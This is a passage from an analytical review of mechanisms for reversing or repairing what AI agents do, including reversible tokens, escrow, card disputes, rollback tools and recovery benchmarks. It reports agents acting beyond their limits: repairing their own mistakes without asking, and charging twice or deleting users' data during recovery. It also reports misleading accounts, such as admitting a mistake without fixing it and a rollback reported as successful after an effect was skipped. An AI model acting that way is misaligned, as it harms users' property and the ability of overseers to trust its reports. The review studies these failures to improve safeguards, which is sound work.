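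R-Pool lets a token holder pay to skip the dispute window. She might hand over 100 recently received tokens and get 95 ordinary ones at once. The investors who fund the pool then wait out the window, which is as long as before. They keep the difference, and bear the loss if the judges claw the 100 tokens back. They can't always avoid that loss by withdrawing early, because a clawback may also reach tokens they have just withdrawn.

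A thief would like to use this service too, so independent raters estimate the risk of a clawback before each swap, and the pool pays less for risky tokens, perhaps 0.6 per token if the risk is 40%. The raters must have their own money in the pool. To stop a thief from getting a good rating and then stealing, each account has a counter that goes up with every payment in or out, and a rating is void once the counter changes.

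If the raters miss a theft, the thief can profit twice. Before stealing, he borrows shares in the pool and sells them. After the clawback has reduced the pool's value, he buys them back cheaply. The designers show that a cap on what the pool pays prevents him from earning more than he would by stealing ordinary, irreversible tokens. If he can borrow at most 10% of the shares, the cap is

1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

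Honest users would then pay at least 9% to avoid a day's wait, which seems far too expensive for ordinary commerce. If he could borrow only 1% of the shares, the minimum fee would fall to about 1%.

### Two-key vaults

In a two-key vault, one key starts a withdrawal, and the owner can cancel it with a second key, kept offline, before a delay ends. The money stays with the owner during the delay, so the vault needs neither judges nor tracing. Wang and colleagues mention a Bitcoin proposal of this kind, with a 24-hour delay, in their 2022 paper.

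This looks like a good arrangement for a company that wants to let an agent make payments. The agent would hold the first key, and the second would go to a member of staff, who could cancel any payment during the delay without having to prove anything. No innocent third party would have received the money yet. But the recipient can't rely on the payment until the delay is over, so the vault suits salaries and supplier invoices better than purchases that a seller must deliver the same day.

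The second key also needs protection. In Reversecoin, a 2015 project, the owner's offline key could either reverse a payment or confirm it immediately. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker could steal such a key or trick the owner into confirming. A vault for agents should probably not allow early confirmation, because a tired employee could remove the delay, without being tricked, by approving whatever the agent requests.

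### Escrow for an agent's purchases

In escrow, a third party or a program holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) specifies how AI agents could use escrow to pay for things like travel, repairs or freelance work. Payments are in stablecoins, tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency. The protocol builds on an existing escrow design by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify.

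Suppose an agent books a hotel room. The hotel reserves the room provisionally until 18:00, and the agent authorises the payment, which moves the money into escrow. Once the hotel confirms the booking, the operator (the company that runs the protocol) *captures* the payment by releasing it to the hotel. If the hotel can't confirm, the operator *voids* the payment and the money returns to the buyer. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can *reclaim* the money herself when the hold expires.

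The escrow and the hotel's booking system run on separate clocks. If the buyer could reclaim her money at 17:55 and the hotel confirmed the booking at 17:56, the hotel would have given away a room for nothing. The protocol therefore sets three deadlines in this order:

last confirmation + safety margin < end of escrow hold ≤ end of hotel's reservation − clock error

If the hold ends at 17:59 and the margin is five minutes, the hotel must confirm before 17:54. The escrow rejects a capture based on any later confirmation. If the hotel confirms in time but network congestion delays the capture past 17:59, the buyer can still reclaim her money and the operator has to pay the hotel.

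This protects a buyer whose seller doesn't deliver, but it does much less for a buyer whose agent booked a room in the wrong city. She has no right to reclaim her money before the hold expires, and by then the hotel will usually have confirmed the booking and received the payment. After that, her refund depends on the hotel's cancellation rules. The protocol keeps a refund window open for at least 30 days by default, but the window only limits how late the escrow will process a refund and doesn't entitle her to one.

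The protocol must also specify who decides whether the seller has delivered. For shipped goods and travel, the operator relies on a signed record that the seller's own system reported delivery, and the buyer has around 24 hours to challenge it. The paper acknowledges that this record doesn't prove that a parcel left the warehouse. The seller already has the money during the challenge, so a refund would come from the seller's account or reserves, or from the operator's pool if those are empty. For work whose quality is a matter of opinion, such as a freelance design, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

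Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, the operator in their reference deployment, and have not yet measured a running system. The protocol's deadlines are a plausible solution to the two-clock problem, but it is not yet known whether five minutes is enough margin in practice.

### Card disputes and the law on automated errors

Card payments can be reversed without anyone holding the money. In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank, which then charges the merchant. Card networks often allow around 120 days for this, and the US Fair Credit Billing Act gives credit-card customers 60 days to dispute an error, counted from the statement on which it appears. Shops still send out goods the same afternoon, even though both periods are much longer than four days.

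The card system can reverse a payment weeks later, even if the merchant has spent the money, because it relies on credit, whereas the token designs rely on custody. The merchant's bank knows who the merchant is and can deduct the amount from later sales or from a reserve. A thief on a blockchain can empty an anonymous account and never use it again. This suggests that agents' payments need long holds mainly when the recipient is unknown or likely to disappear.

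A long window helps only if the customer has a valid reason to dispute the payment, such as failure to deliver. If an agent chose the wrong product and the intended merchant delivered it, a chargeback will often fail. The rules on unauthorised use may not help either, because the customer gave the agent her card.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets a person escape the effect of certain errors in automated transactions. It covers errors the person makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, not errors made by the person's own agent. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives her no chance to correct it. She must notify the seller promptly once she learns of the error and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have benefited from them.

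If her own shopping agent orders 100 instead of 10, this rule doesn't obviously help. The agent made the error, and she never dealt with the seller's system. She might argue that the mistake was her badly worded instruction, but she gave that instruction to her own agent. A confirmation page would also normally defeat her claim, even if her agent clicked through it and she never saw it. Section 14 of the same Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. For errors that its specific rules don't cover, section 10 refers to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

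A company whose agent offers a laptop at a tenth of its price can't rely on the rule either, because it protects only individuals. Section 10 has another provision for parties who have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors in transmission. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have revealed. Firms whose agents trade with each other regularly could put broader terms in their contracts and state that these cover an agent's mistakes.

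### How long the window should be

Longer windows catch more mistakes but delay more legitimate actions. To see how much, suppose that the time it takes someone to notice a mistake follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two days. This is an assumption for illustration. It means that an unnoticed mistake has the same chance of coming to light on each further day. The share of mistakes that people notice within W days is then 1 − e^(−W/2):

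| Window | Share of mistakes noticed in time |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 39% |
| 2 days | 63% |
| 4 days | 86% |
| 8 days | 98% |

A four-day window catches 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%, of mistakes and delays every legitimate action by four days. If 10 payments in 1,000 are mistaken, it stops eight or nine of them and delays the 990 legitimate payments by a combined 3,960 days. Doubling the window to eight days adds another 3,960 days of delay and catches only about one more mistake.

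Whether this is worth it depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the share of payments that are mistaken, L the loss from a mistake that nobody stops, and c the cost of delaying a legitimate payment by one day. The expected cost per payment is

pL · e^(−W/2) + (1 − p) · cW

With p = 1%, L = £1,000 and c = £1, this is lowest for a window of about 3.2 days. If L is £10,000, the best window is about 7.8 days, and if L is below about £200, it is best to have no window. A fixed window for all of an agent's payments would therefore be too long for small ones and too short for large ones.

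Noticing mistakes sooner is often better than holding actions longer. If an alert reduced the mean time to notice from two days to one, a two-day window would catch the same 86%. A very short window helps only if someone is watching at that moment. The shop that holds deletions for ten minutes would almost never benefit if its staff discovered mistakes only when customers complained.

The 86% figure is probably too optimistic for ERC-20R. If the judges need two of the four days to order a freeze, the sender has only two days to notice the mistake, and the figure falls to 63%. If a fifth of all mistakes are also never noticed, it falls to about 51%. However, ERC-20R causes less delay than in the calculation, because recipients can immediately pass recent tokens on to anyone who will take them. In a vault, every payment waits for the whole period.

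### Late reversals and the custodian's power

Senders can also use a cancellation window to cheat. In 2018 Dean Eigenmann drafted a reversible token that let the sender recall a payment within 30 days. Wang and colleagues point out that Bob could pay Alice for a service and take his money back on day 28, after she has done the work. Under their own design, Bob would have to convince the judges, and he would lose his deposit if they rejected the freeze. If they allowed the freeze but he lost the trial, the deposit could go to Alice as compensation.

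This should deter the most obvious fraud, but much depends on what evidence the judges can get. A theft often leaves traces, such as the use of a known bug. But if an agent with valid keys buys something its owner never wanted, the payment looks the same as one she wanted and now regrets. Wang and colleagues ask for evidence that a transfer was *unauthorised*, so judges who took this literally might reject honest claims of mistake along with dishonest ones. The conditions in section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act seem more suitable. Under them, Bob could not undo the deal after benefiting from Alice's work, whether or not his agent had made a mistake. The Agentic Settlement Protocol protects Alice more simply, by letting the seller's rules determine refunds, but buyers then get only the refunds the seller chose to offer.

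Whoever can stop an action also gains power over other people's property. This is a minor concern with Cordon, where a company mostly delays the work of its own agent. It is more serious with ERC-20R, where a panel can freeze an honest person's tokens for months during a trial, or part of the funds of an exchange that happened to receive some of the disputed tokens.

Wang and colleagues limit this power in several ways. Judges can't freeze a payment after the window has closed, and only someone directly affected by the payment can ask them to. Judges' pay doesn't depend on how they vote. To make bribery harder, the system could keep the judges' identities secret until all have voted, although the researchers concede that bribery would still be possible. They also suggest that the system could remove judges who often vote with a small minority. This could backfire, since a judge who wants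 to keep the job would have a reason to guess how the others will vote instead of weighing the evidence.

The power to freeze tokens isn't new. Wang and colleagues note that Paxos, which issued a token called BUSD, already claimed the right to freeze and remove the funds of anyone it believed to be engaged in illicit activity. A random panel with a four-day limit has fairly modest power by comparison.

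The operator of the Agentic Settlement Protocol has less freedom than either. In the default mode, it can send escrowed money only to the seller, minus a fee, or back to the buyer. It can pause new deposits and captures, for example if a stablecoin loses its value, but nobody can pause the buyer's right to reclaim her money after the hold expires. The operator could still release the money to a seller who never delivered. The buyer would then have to challenge the operator's record of the delivery, and if the seller had no money left, the operator would have to pay her refund.

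## Experiments on repairing what an agent changed

Few researchers have built anything that repairs an agent's changes. Of the 435 works in the June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents*, 27 (about 6%) have a rollback mechanism. Some roll back an agent's memory, others a workflow (a task in progress) or an external effect. The survey is not a complete census of the literature, so the share in the whole field could be different.

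Repairing one of these does not repair the others. Deleting an agent's memory of a payment does not refund the money, and it may remove the only record of why the agent paid. The survey therefore recommends that external effects remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them.

The experiments also measure different things. Some check whether the earlier state came back, others check whether the agent finished its task, and one measures whether people liked how the agent cleaned up. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

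### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools by how far someone can repair the effects of a successful call. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that agents use to find and call tools.

| Class | What someone can repair | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs repair | Act freely | 333 |
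| R1, restorable | The earlier state, exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Possibly everything, but only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

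Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are irreversible according to draft labels that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. The classifier also treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

The only human review of the labels was not independent. Sufi, one of the two authors, looked at 150 tools. He rated the first nine individually, one of them on an AI's recommendation, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for almost all the rest. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 73 ratings that differed from the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

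Most of the mismatches are in the middle of the scale. The review's labels matched the registry's for 58 of 68 tools at the two ends (R0 and R4), but for only 17 of 80 in between. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable, one kept that label after review. The overall match of 75 out of 148 probably understates agreement across the registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool and these are rare. Weighting each class by its size gives agreement of about 74%. The higher figure is little help to a company that wants to know which mistakes it can repair, because those are the tools on which the two sets of labels disagree.

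Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the classes could be used to decide when an agent must stop and ask. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs through a guard that classifies a call as irreversible if it could send data out after the agent has read some. Among the runs in which an attack succeeded, they could link 29 to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule requiring approval before every write would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested nine more approvals than the simpler rule's 1,895. It caught the 11 additional attacks only because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Nobody paused an agent during the test, so the replay does not show whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

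### Saved copies and later work

The more useful experiments in the same paper tested specific repairs. In the first set, the test software saved a copy of a file, let an agent's editing tool change the file, and then tried to undo the change by three methods. One method restored the whole saved copy. Another did so only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's edit.

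| After the agent's edit | Write the copy back | Write it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

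The results were the same for all four versions of the file. When the software couldn't save a copy, it didn't make the edit.

Restoring the saved copy returns every byte to its state before the agent acted. A test that compares only the starting and final states would therefore give it a perfect score, even if it erased work a colleague had done in the meantime.

Undoing an agent's Git commit failed in two cases. A commit is a saved set of changes, and the usual way to undo one is to move the branch back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had made a commit afterwards, the command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk. The command also failed after a commit that completed a merge of two branches, because it did not restore the markers of the unfinished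 merge. The registry had labelled Git's commit tool restorable without mentioning either case.

The tests on SQLite, a small database program, had similar results. If the tool created a table and a colleague then added a row, deleting the table made the database look as it had at the start but erased the colleague's row. In another test, the tool changed a value, and the database's rollback command did nothing because the change was already final. The conditional repair that suited the shop's customer record also worked here. It restored the saved value only if the row still held the agent's value. This repair kept later edits to other rows and changed nothing if a colleague had edited the same row.

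A fixed label can also hide differences between programs. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different test conditions, so the difference may not be due to the browsers alone, but "close tab" clearly doesn't belong to a single class.

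These experiments measure restored state directly and check separately whether later work survived. But Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo goes wrong in ordinary use. The colleague had always finished before the undo began, which leaves out the harder case of two people writing at once. The test software did all the repairs, so the results don't show whether an agent would choose the right repair.

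### Compensation from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the repair out of the agent's hands. RAC is software that sits between an agent and its tools:

1. It records every tool call in a log, with the inputs and the result.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC tries it again. Otherwise, or if the retries fail too, it asks a language model to find another tool for the job.
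3. If that doesn't work either, RAC goes back through the log in reverse order and calls the counterpart of each completed action. To undo a flight booking, it calls the cancellation tool with the confirmation number from the booking.
4. It adds a summary of the failure and the repairs to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

This is a saga, but nobody has to plan its steps in advance, because the log records whatever the agent did. The developer of the agent or the maker of a tool can list the counterparts. If neither has, RAC asks a language model to guess them, as it did in most of the tests. Perera and colleagues call the recovery deterministic, but that word fits the log and the order of the repairs better than the choice of each repair.

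The experiments compared RAC with an ordinary agent built on LangGraph, the same agent with recovery instructions added to its prompt, and SagaLLM, which plans a task and its compensations beforehand. On τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service, the ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. RAC succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99%. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC, but success included declining a task and leaving no changes behind. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

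RAC seemed less necessary on five harder planning tasks whose instructions listed what might go wrong. The ordinary agent solved all five in every run and used about as much text as RAC. SagaLLM used several times as much on most of the tasks and sometimes made dozens of needless compensations. For one of the tasks, the paper reports that RAC succeeded in three out of three runs in one table but one out of three in another, apparently with the same model.

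The strongest results came from three new tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs, SagaLLM in four, the agent with recovery instructions in three and the ordinary agent in none. However, only one of these tasks clearly tests undoing. In the first, a machine is briefly out of order, so retrying is enough (though retries can create duplicates). In the second, the machine never recovers, and RAC succeeded without compensating for anything. In the third, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the last booking fails and it must cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, and in none of three with the more capable GPT-5.4.

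Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations and say that firm conclusions need more runs. Six runs are too few to compare the models or to support the paper's claim that the method is a guarantee. The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution, because SagaLLM's published code didn't run, its developers didn't reply, and Perera and colleagues had to repair the code themselves.

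When RAC finds no counterpart for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is the most worrying part of the design. The researchers defend this with the example of a command that prints text on a screen. No "unprint" command exists, and they argue that stopping with an error each time would make RAC unusable. But an email service may have no unsend command either. If the shop's agent refunds a customer, emails her and then hits an error, RAC could reverse the refund, skip the email and report that the rollback succeeded, and the agent would carry on as if the customer had never been told about the refund.

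This could be common, because if Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels are even roughly right, more than half of the tools that change anything have no adequate counterpart. Their classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which is safer but leads to more interruptions. Labelling each tool "no effect", "undo with this tool" or "cannot be undone" would avoid most of the problem. RAC could then skip the screen command and still warn somebody about the email. Perera and colleagues leave such options to future work.

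These tests measure task success, which includes a clean refusal, and the resources used to achieve it. They provide little evidence about mistakes that cause no error, because the new tasks all involve a machine or a booking that visibly fails. RAC can check for such mistakes if a developer writes a suitable prompt.

### Mistakes that cause no error

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) presents a test built from ag mistakes that return a success message, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at simulated tasks in customer service, tool use and everyday apps. A program flagged changes that departed from the correct solution, and the researchers selected 129 of them. For each one, they saved the conversation and the state of the simulated world just after the mistake, so that any agent could take over from the same point.

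Twelve models then continued from these checkpoints in 5,760 runs, each with one of four levels of help. The model was given no help, told only that an earlier action was a mistake, or told which action was the mistake. At the highest level, it received a repair plan that explained the damage and how to undo it, if a way was known.

Dokme and colleagues score whether the agent restored the state separately from whether it completed the task. A run *corrects* the error if the wrong change is gone at the end. For a *complete recovery*, the agent must also finish the original task and leave protected data intact. In the customer-service tasks, it must also follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the mistake.

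| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told there was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action it was | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, performed best by a wide margin, although it did not do the everyday-app tasks, on which the open-weight models scored low. Most surprisingly, pointing out the mistake helped little. Most models had the wrong action in the conversation and recognised that it was wrong, but still did not undo it. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the agent to undo a mistake after a monitor flags it.

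Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 had none, and left the other 57 as unknown. Among mistakes with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% with a plan and recovered completely from 54%. Twelve of the 57 were never corrected by any model, even with the plan.

A mistake is "proven impossible" to correct when no sequence of actions can restore the original state. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist, and the agent placed an order for a share instead. The simulated broker can cancel an order but can't delete it from the records, so an agent that cancelled the order would still fail the correction test. Most customers would be satisfied with the cancellation, which is a form of compensation. In 30 task histories that the researchers examined step by step, nine mistakes became impossible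 to correct at the moment of the action, 14 could still be corrected at the end, and the other seven were unclear.

Task success did not reliably show that the damage had been repaired. In the everyday-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original test left mistakes in place, including duplicate payments. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B with a plan corrected 10 of 38 customer-service mistakes but achieved the user's goal in none of those runs. In one set of tasks, agents later undid their own repairs in 13 of the 84 runs that had corrected a mistake with a plan.

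The models were also weak at telling the user about their mistakes. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the mistake in 74% of its customer-service runs on fixable errors, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the mistake in 61% of such runs and corrected none of them. Someone reading only the conversation might reasonably have expected a repair.

Scores depend heavily on whether an agent must ask before repairing its own mistake. Dokme and colleagues let it act first and explain afterwards, because the repair only restores what the user had. In repeated runs on fixable customer-service errors, GPT-6.1-sol made 32 complete recoveries out of 54 when it knew which action was wrong. Only two of those would count if the user had to agree beforehand. When the agent had a repair plan that told it to ask, it made 44 complete recoveries, and 43 would count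 under the stricter rule. So the model can ask for permission but rarely does so without being told to. Acting first seems fine for switching off roaming on the wrong line, but less so where somebody may have come to rely on the mistaken change.

The study has some gaps. In the main test, each model had one attempt per checkpoint and level of help, and most were repairing another model's mistake. All the fixable customer-service errors came from 14 telecom tasks, so they are similar. Only 27 of the 129 mistakes were reviewed individually, while the program and an AI scan checked the rest. An AI judge decided whether agents had told users the truth. Two authors agreed with it on all 60 answers they checked, but these covered only ten conversations. Still, this is the most convincing of the experiments on agents, because the mistakes are real and the scoring does not count a finished task as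 a repaired one.

### What people want from a repair

When nobody can restore the earlier state, there may be several reasonable ways to respond. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people which they preferred. They first had 20 people with programming skills each read about harm that an agent had caused, compare two recovery plans and explain their choice. The researchers drew eight criteria from these explanations, including speed, focus, thoroughness, avoidance of new harm and respect for the user's choices.

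A further 230 people then used the criteria to rate pairs of plans, producing 1,130 comparisons. They tended to choose plans that were fast and narrowly aimed at the main problem. With the other ratings held equal, they were less likely to choose the more thorough plan. Their preferences also depended on context. For example, respect for the user's choices counted for more when the harm involved mental-health support.

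People often disagreed about the same pair. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two plans were equally popular overall, the raters chose the same one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a real difference in values. It may also be partly noise, since each person had to score two plans on eight criteria for five unfamiliar situations, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

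The researchers used the comparisons to train a small model that predicts which plan people would choose. To test it, they built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. The tasks use 25 starting situations, such as a malicious program or a leaked file, each with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task, the small model chose one, and Claude carried it out. In a second version, GPT-4.1 chose the plan by applying the eight criteria. In a third, Claude worked without the selection step.

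Thirty people watched videos of the attempts in pairs and chose the better one. On a scale like the one used to rate chess players, the trained model scored 120 points above Claude alone, and the version with written criteria scored 75 points above it. These scores mean that people would prefer the trained model to Claude alone about 67% of the time, and the version with written criteria about 61% of the time. Both gains were statistically significant. The gap between the two methods was smaller, and an AI judge ranked them in the opposite order, so it isn't clear that training on human choices works better than writing the criteria down.

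BackBench measures human approval, and no program checks whether the harm is gone. The viewers were told to count only actions the agent had completed, but they could still prefer the better of two failures, so the scores don't show how often any agent succeeded. Each agent also received a description of the harm at the start, so the test doesn't measure whether agents can detect harm, which most models in SecondChance would have needed to do.

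People can also approve of a repair that leaves some of the harm in place. In one BackBench task, an agent has posted a link to a spreadsheet of employees' private details in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who can open the file and posts the link in the right channel. A viewer might well approve, and it is hard to think of a better response, but anyone who opened the spreadsheet in the meantime has seen the details. A system trained on the preference for quick and narrow plans could learn to fix only the visible damage. A company that used such a model to choose repairs would need a separate check for any remaining harm.

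## Experiments in which recovery did further harm

An agent that tries to recover from a failure can leave things worse than the failure did. For example, a company's agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service takes the money and sends a confirmation, but the connection drops and the agent gets only a timeout error. It could get the same error if its request had never arrived, so it can't tell from the error whether the payment went through. If the agent pays again, the company may be charged twice, and if it gives up, the subscription may lapse.

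Engineers call this a *lost acknowledgement*, and there are two standard ways to deal with it. The agent can check with the service whether the payment exists before trying again, or it can send the same idempotency key with both requests. The first works only if the service lets the agent look up past payments, and the second only if the service keeps a record of the keys. The agent's own log is not enough, because it lacks the confirmation that Robust Agent Compensation uses from its log to cancel a booking.

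### Paying twice

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or paging an engineer. Each trial was a pair of runs from the same starting point. In one, everything worked; in the other, a service carried out the agent's request, but the test software then suppressed the confirmation. The main study consisted of 2,880 pairs and used two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B), two agent frameworks and three recovery methods.

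The agents completed 83.54% of the tasks without the fault. When the fault was present, they recovered in 46.72% of the pairs in which they had completed the task normally. A run counted as a recovery only if it reached the goal and every required effect happened exactly once. It is sensible to exclude pairs in which the agent failed even without a fault, because they can't be used to measure recovery.

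| Method | Recovered, among pairs where the agent could do the task | Duplicate effects, among all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry: repeat a failed call up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Send an idempotency key with each change | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal of calls, without querying the service | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal barely helped, because it could not show whether the service had acted. Keys did somewhat better, but with only 12 tasks the true improvement could be anywhere from zero to about 24 percentage points.

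These models are far weaker than the ones companies would use for payments, so Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Without the fault, the commercial models completed about 79% of the tasks. With naive retry, they recovered in only 21% of the pairs they could complete without the fault, and produced duplicates in 66% (Gemini) and 51% (GLM) of all pairs. It isn't clear why they recovered less often than the small models. Naive retry is a rule in the software around the model, so a more capable model may get little chance to prevent the duplicate.

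### Keys need a service that checks them

The modest benefit of keys in the main study is an average over very different services. In the three of the 12 tasks where the service recognised keys, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. With naive retry, agents had charged twice in 60% of the subscription trials and sent the money twice in 35% of the bank transfers.

Three other tasks were safe without keys. The database rejected a repeat of the same structural change, Git rejected a release tag that already existed, and repeating a change to web traffic routing set the same route again. The services in the remaining six tasks ignored the keys. With keys, five of these tasks produced a duplicate in every trial, and the sixth did so in 45% of trials. All 436 duplicates with keys came from these six tasks.

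Sah and colleagues tested whether the services were the problem by making all 12 recognise keys and retesting the commercial models. Recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24% of competent runs, with no duplicates in 960 trials. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model returned an invalid response before calling any tool. In the other four, the service correctly ignored the repeat, but the model failed at a later step.

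This is strong evidence that keys work when the service honours them, at least for a single lost confirmation. It also means the company deploying the agent can't fix the problem alone. Before letting an agent make payments, the company could check whether each service honours keys and how long it stores them. The simulated services stored keys only for the length of one trial and never restarted, so the study doesn't test what happens when a real service has lost a key before the agent retries.

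### When the failure happens

The right response also depends on how far the request got. Sah and colleagues compared three kinds of failure on four tasks that consist of several steps, using the commercial models. They also added a fourth method, which checks whether the change exists before repeating it. The figures are shares of competent runs that recovered:

| When the failure happened | Naive retry | Idempotency keys | Check, then retry |
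|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

If an action fails before changing anything, retrying is harmless and extra recovery mechanisms don't help. A failure partway through is much harder to deal with. Checking the current state before retrying worked in only one of the four tasks, a switch between two versions of a web service, where the agent could see that the new version was already running and continue from there. In the Git task, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that blocked the next command. In the storage task, the check couldn't detect a half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again.

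The researchers added the checking method after the main study, so its results are more exploratory. In another run, on all 12 tasks with the confirmation lost, agents using the method recovered in every competent trial. But in several of those tasks the agent had no way to check and didn't retry, which counted as a success because the change had always gone through. If the request had never arrived, an agent that didn't retry would leave the bill unpaid.

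### Failures that nobody planned

Agents can also cause duplicates even when no message is lost. Many agents write short blocks of code that call several services in a row. Suppose a block adds a laptop to a shopping cart, saves a delivery address and then crashes because of a bug in its third line. The laptop and the address are already in the shop's database. The agent sees an error, rewrites the whole block and runs it from the top, which can add a second laptop to the cart.

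Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for such cases in 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. They found about 1,900 blocks of code that appeared to have changed something before they failed. After about 70% of these, the agent issued the same changes again. The researchers re-executed the recorded code for a random sample of 200, comparing the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run.

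Trofimov and Novikov used the databases to confirm a partial change in 145 cases, and the outcome was clear in 143 of them. In 30 of the 143 (21%), the agent did harm while recovering, meaning that it made a change the task didn't allow. After adjusting for their heavier sampling of newer models, they estimate that 24.6% of confirmed partial changes led to harm, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

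The harm was of three kinds:

- In 20 cases the agent repeated something it had already done.
- In four it destroyed something unrelated to the failure, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled beforehand.
- In six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product or saving an address with the text of a message where the street should be.

The agents almost never repaired this damage. It was still there at the end of the run in 49 of the 51 harmful recoveries, a count that includes cases in which the databases could not confirm the earlier partial change. This fits the results of SecondChance, in which most models failed to undo a mistake even when told which action was wrong, information these agents were not given.

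Trofimov and Novikov tested a safeguard that watches for repeated calls. It raises an alarm if the first block after a failure calls a tool that the failed block had already used successfully to create or add something. The alarm was usually right, and it caught 75% of the duplications, but only 41% of all the harmful recoveries and 15% of those by models from 2025 and 2026. When an agent orders the wrong product for the first time, there is no earlier order to match. To catch that error, a monitor would have to compare the order with what the user asked for, which is much harder to automate.

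### How far the sample reaches

Three models account for 123 of the 143 cases. Of these, 77 came from one agent running gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and the other 46 came from the older GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Only nine of the original 200 cases involved models from 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, partly because the database comparison covered the mail, file and payment apps less well.

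The overall rate doesn't depend on gpt-oss-20b, because without it 19 of 66 recoveries were harmful, or 29%. The mix of harms depends on it much more. Seven of its 11 harmful recoveries involved harm other than duplication, compared with two of 17 for GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The difference may come from this one agent, so it is too early to conclude that newer models cause fewer duplicates and more deletions.

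Two language models labelled the harm, and they agreed on whether a recovery was harmful in 169 of the 200 cases. The researchers used the database to settle the disagreements, and one researcher reviewed every case labelled harmful. These checks make false positives less likely, but some of the 30 wrong actions may have had little to do with the failure. An agent that orders the wrong product after an error might have ordered it without the error too.

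### Who chooses the key

Using keys to prevent the duplicates requires identifying which calls are repeats. A conventional program can save a key and send it again when it retries a call, but an agent that rewrites its code may not recognise that line 4 of the new block does the same thing as line 2 of the old one.

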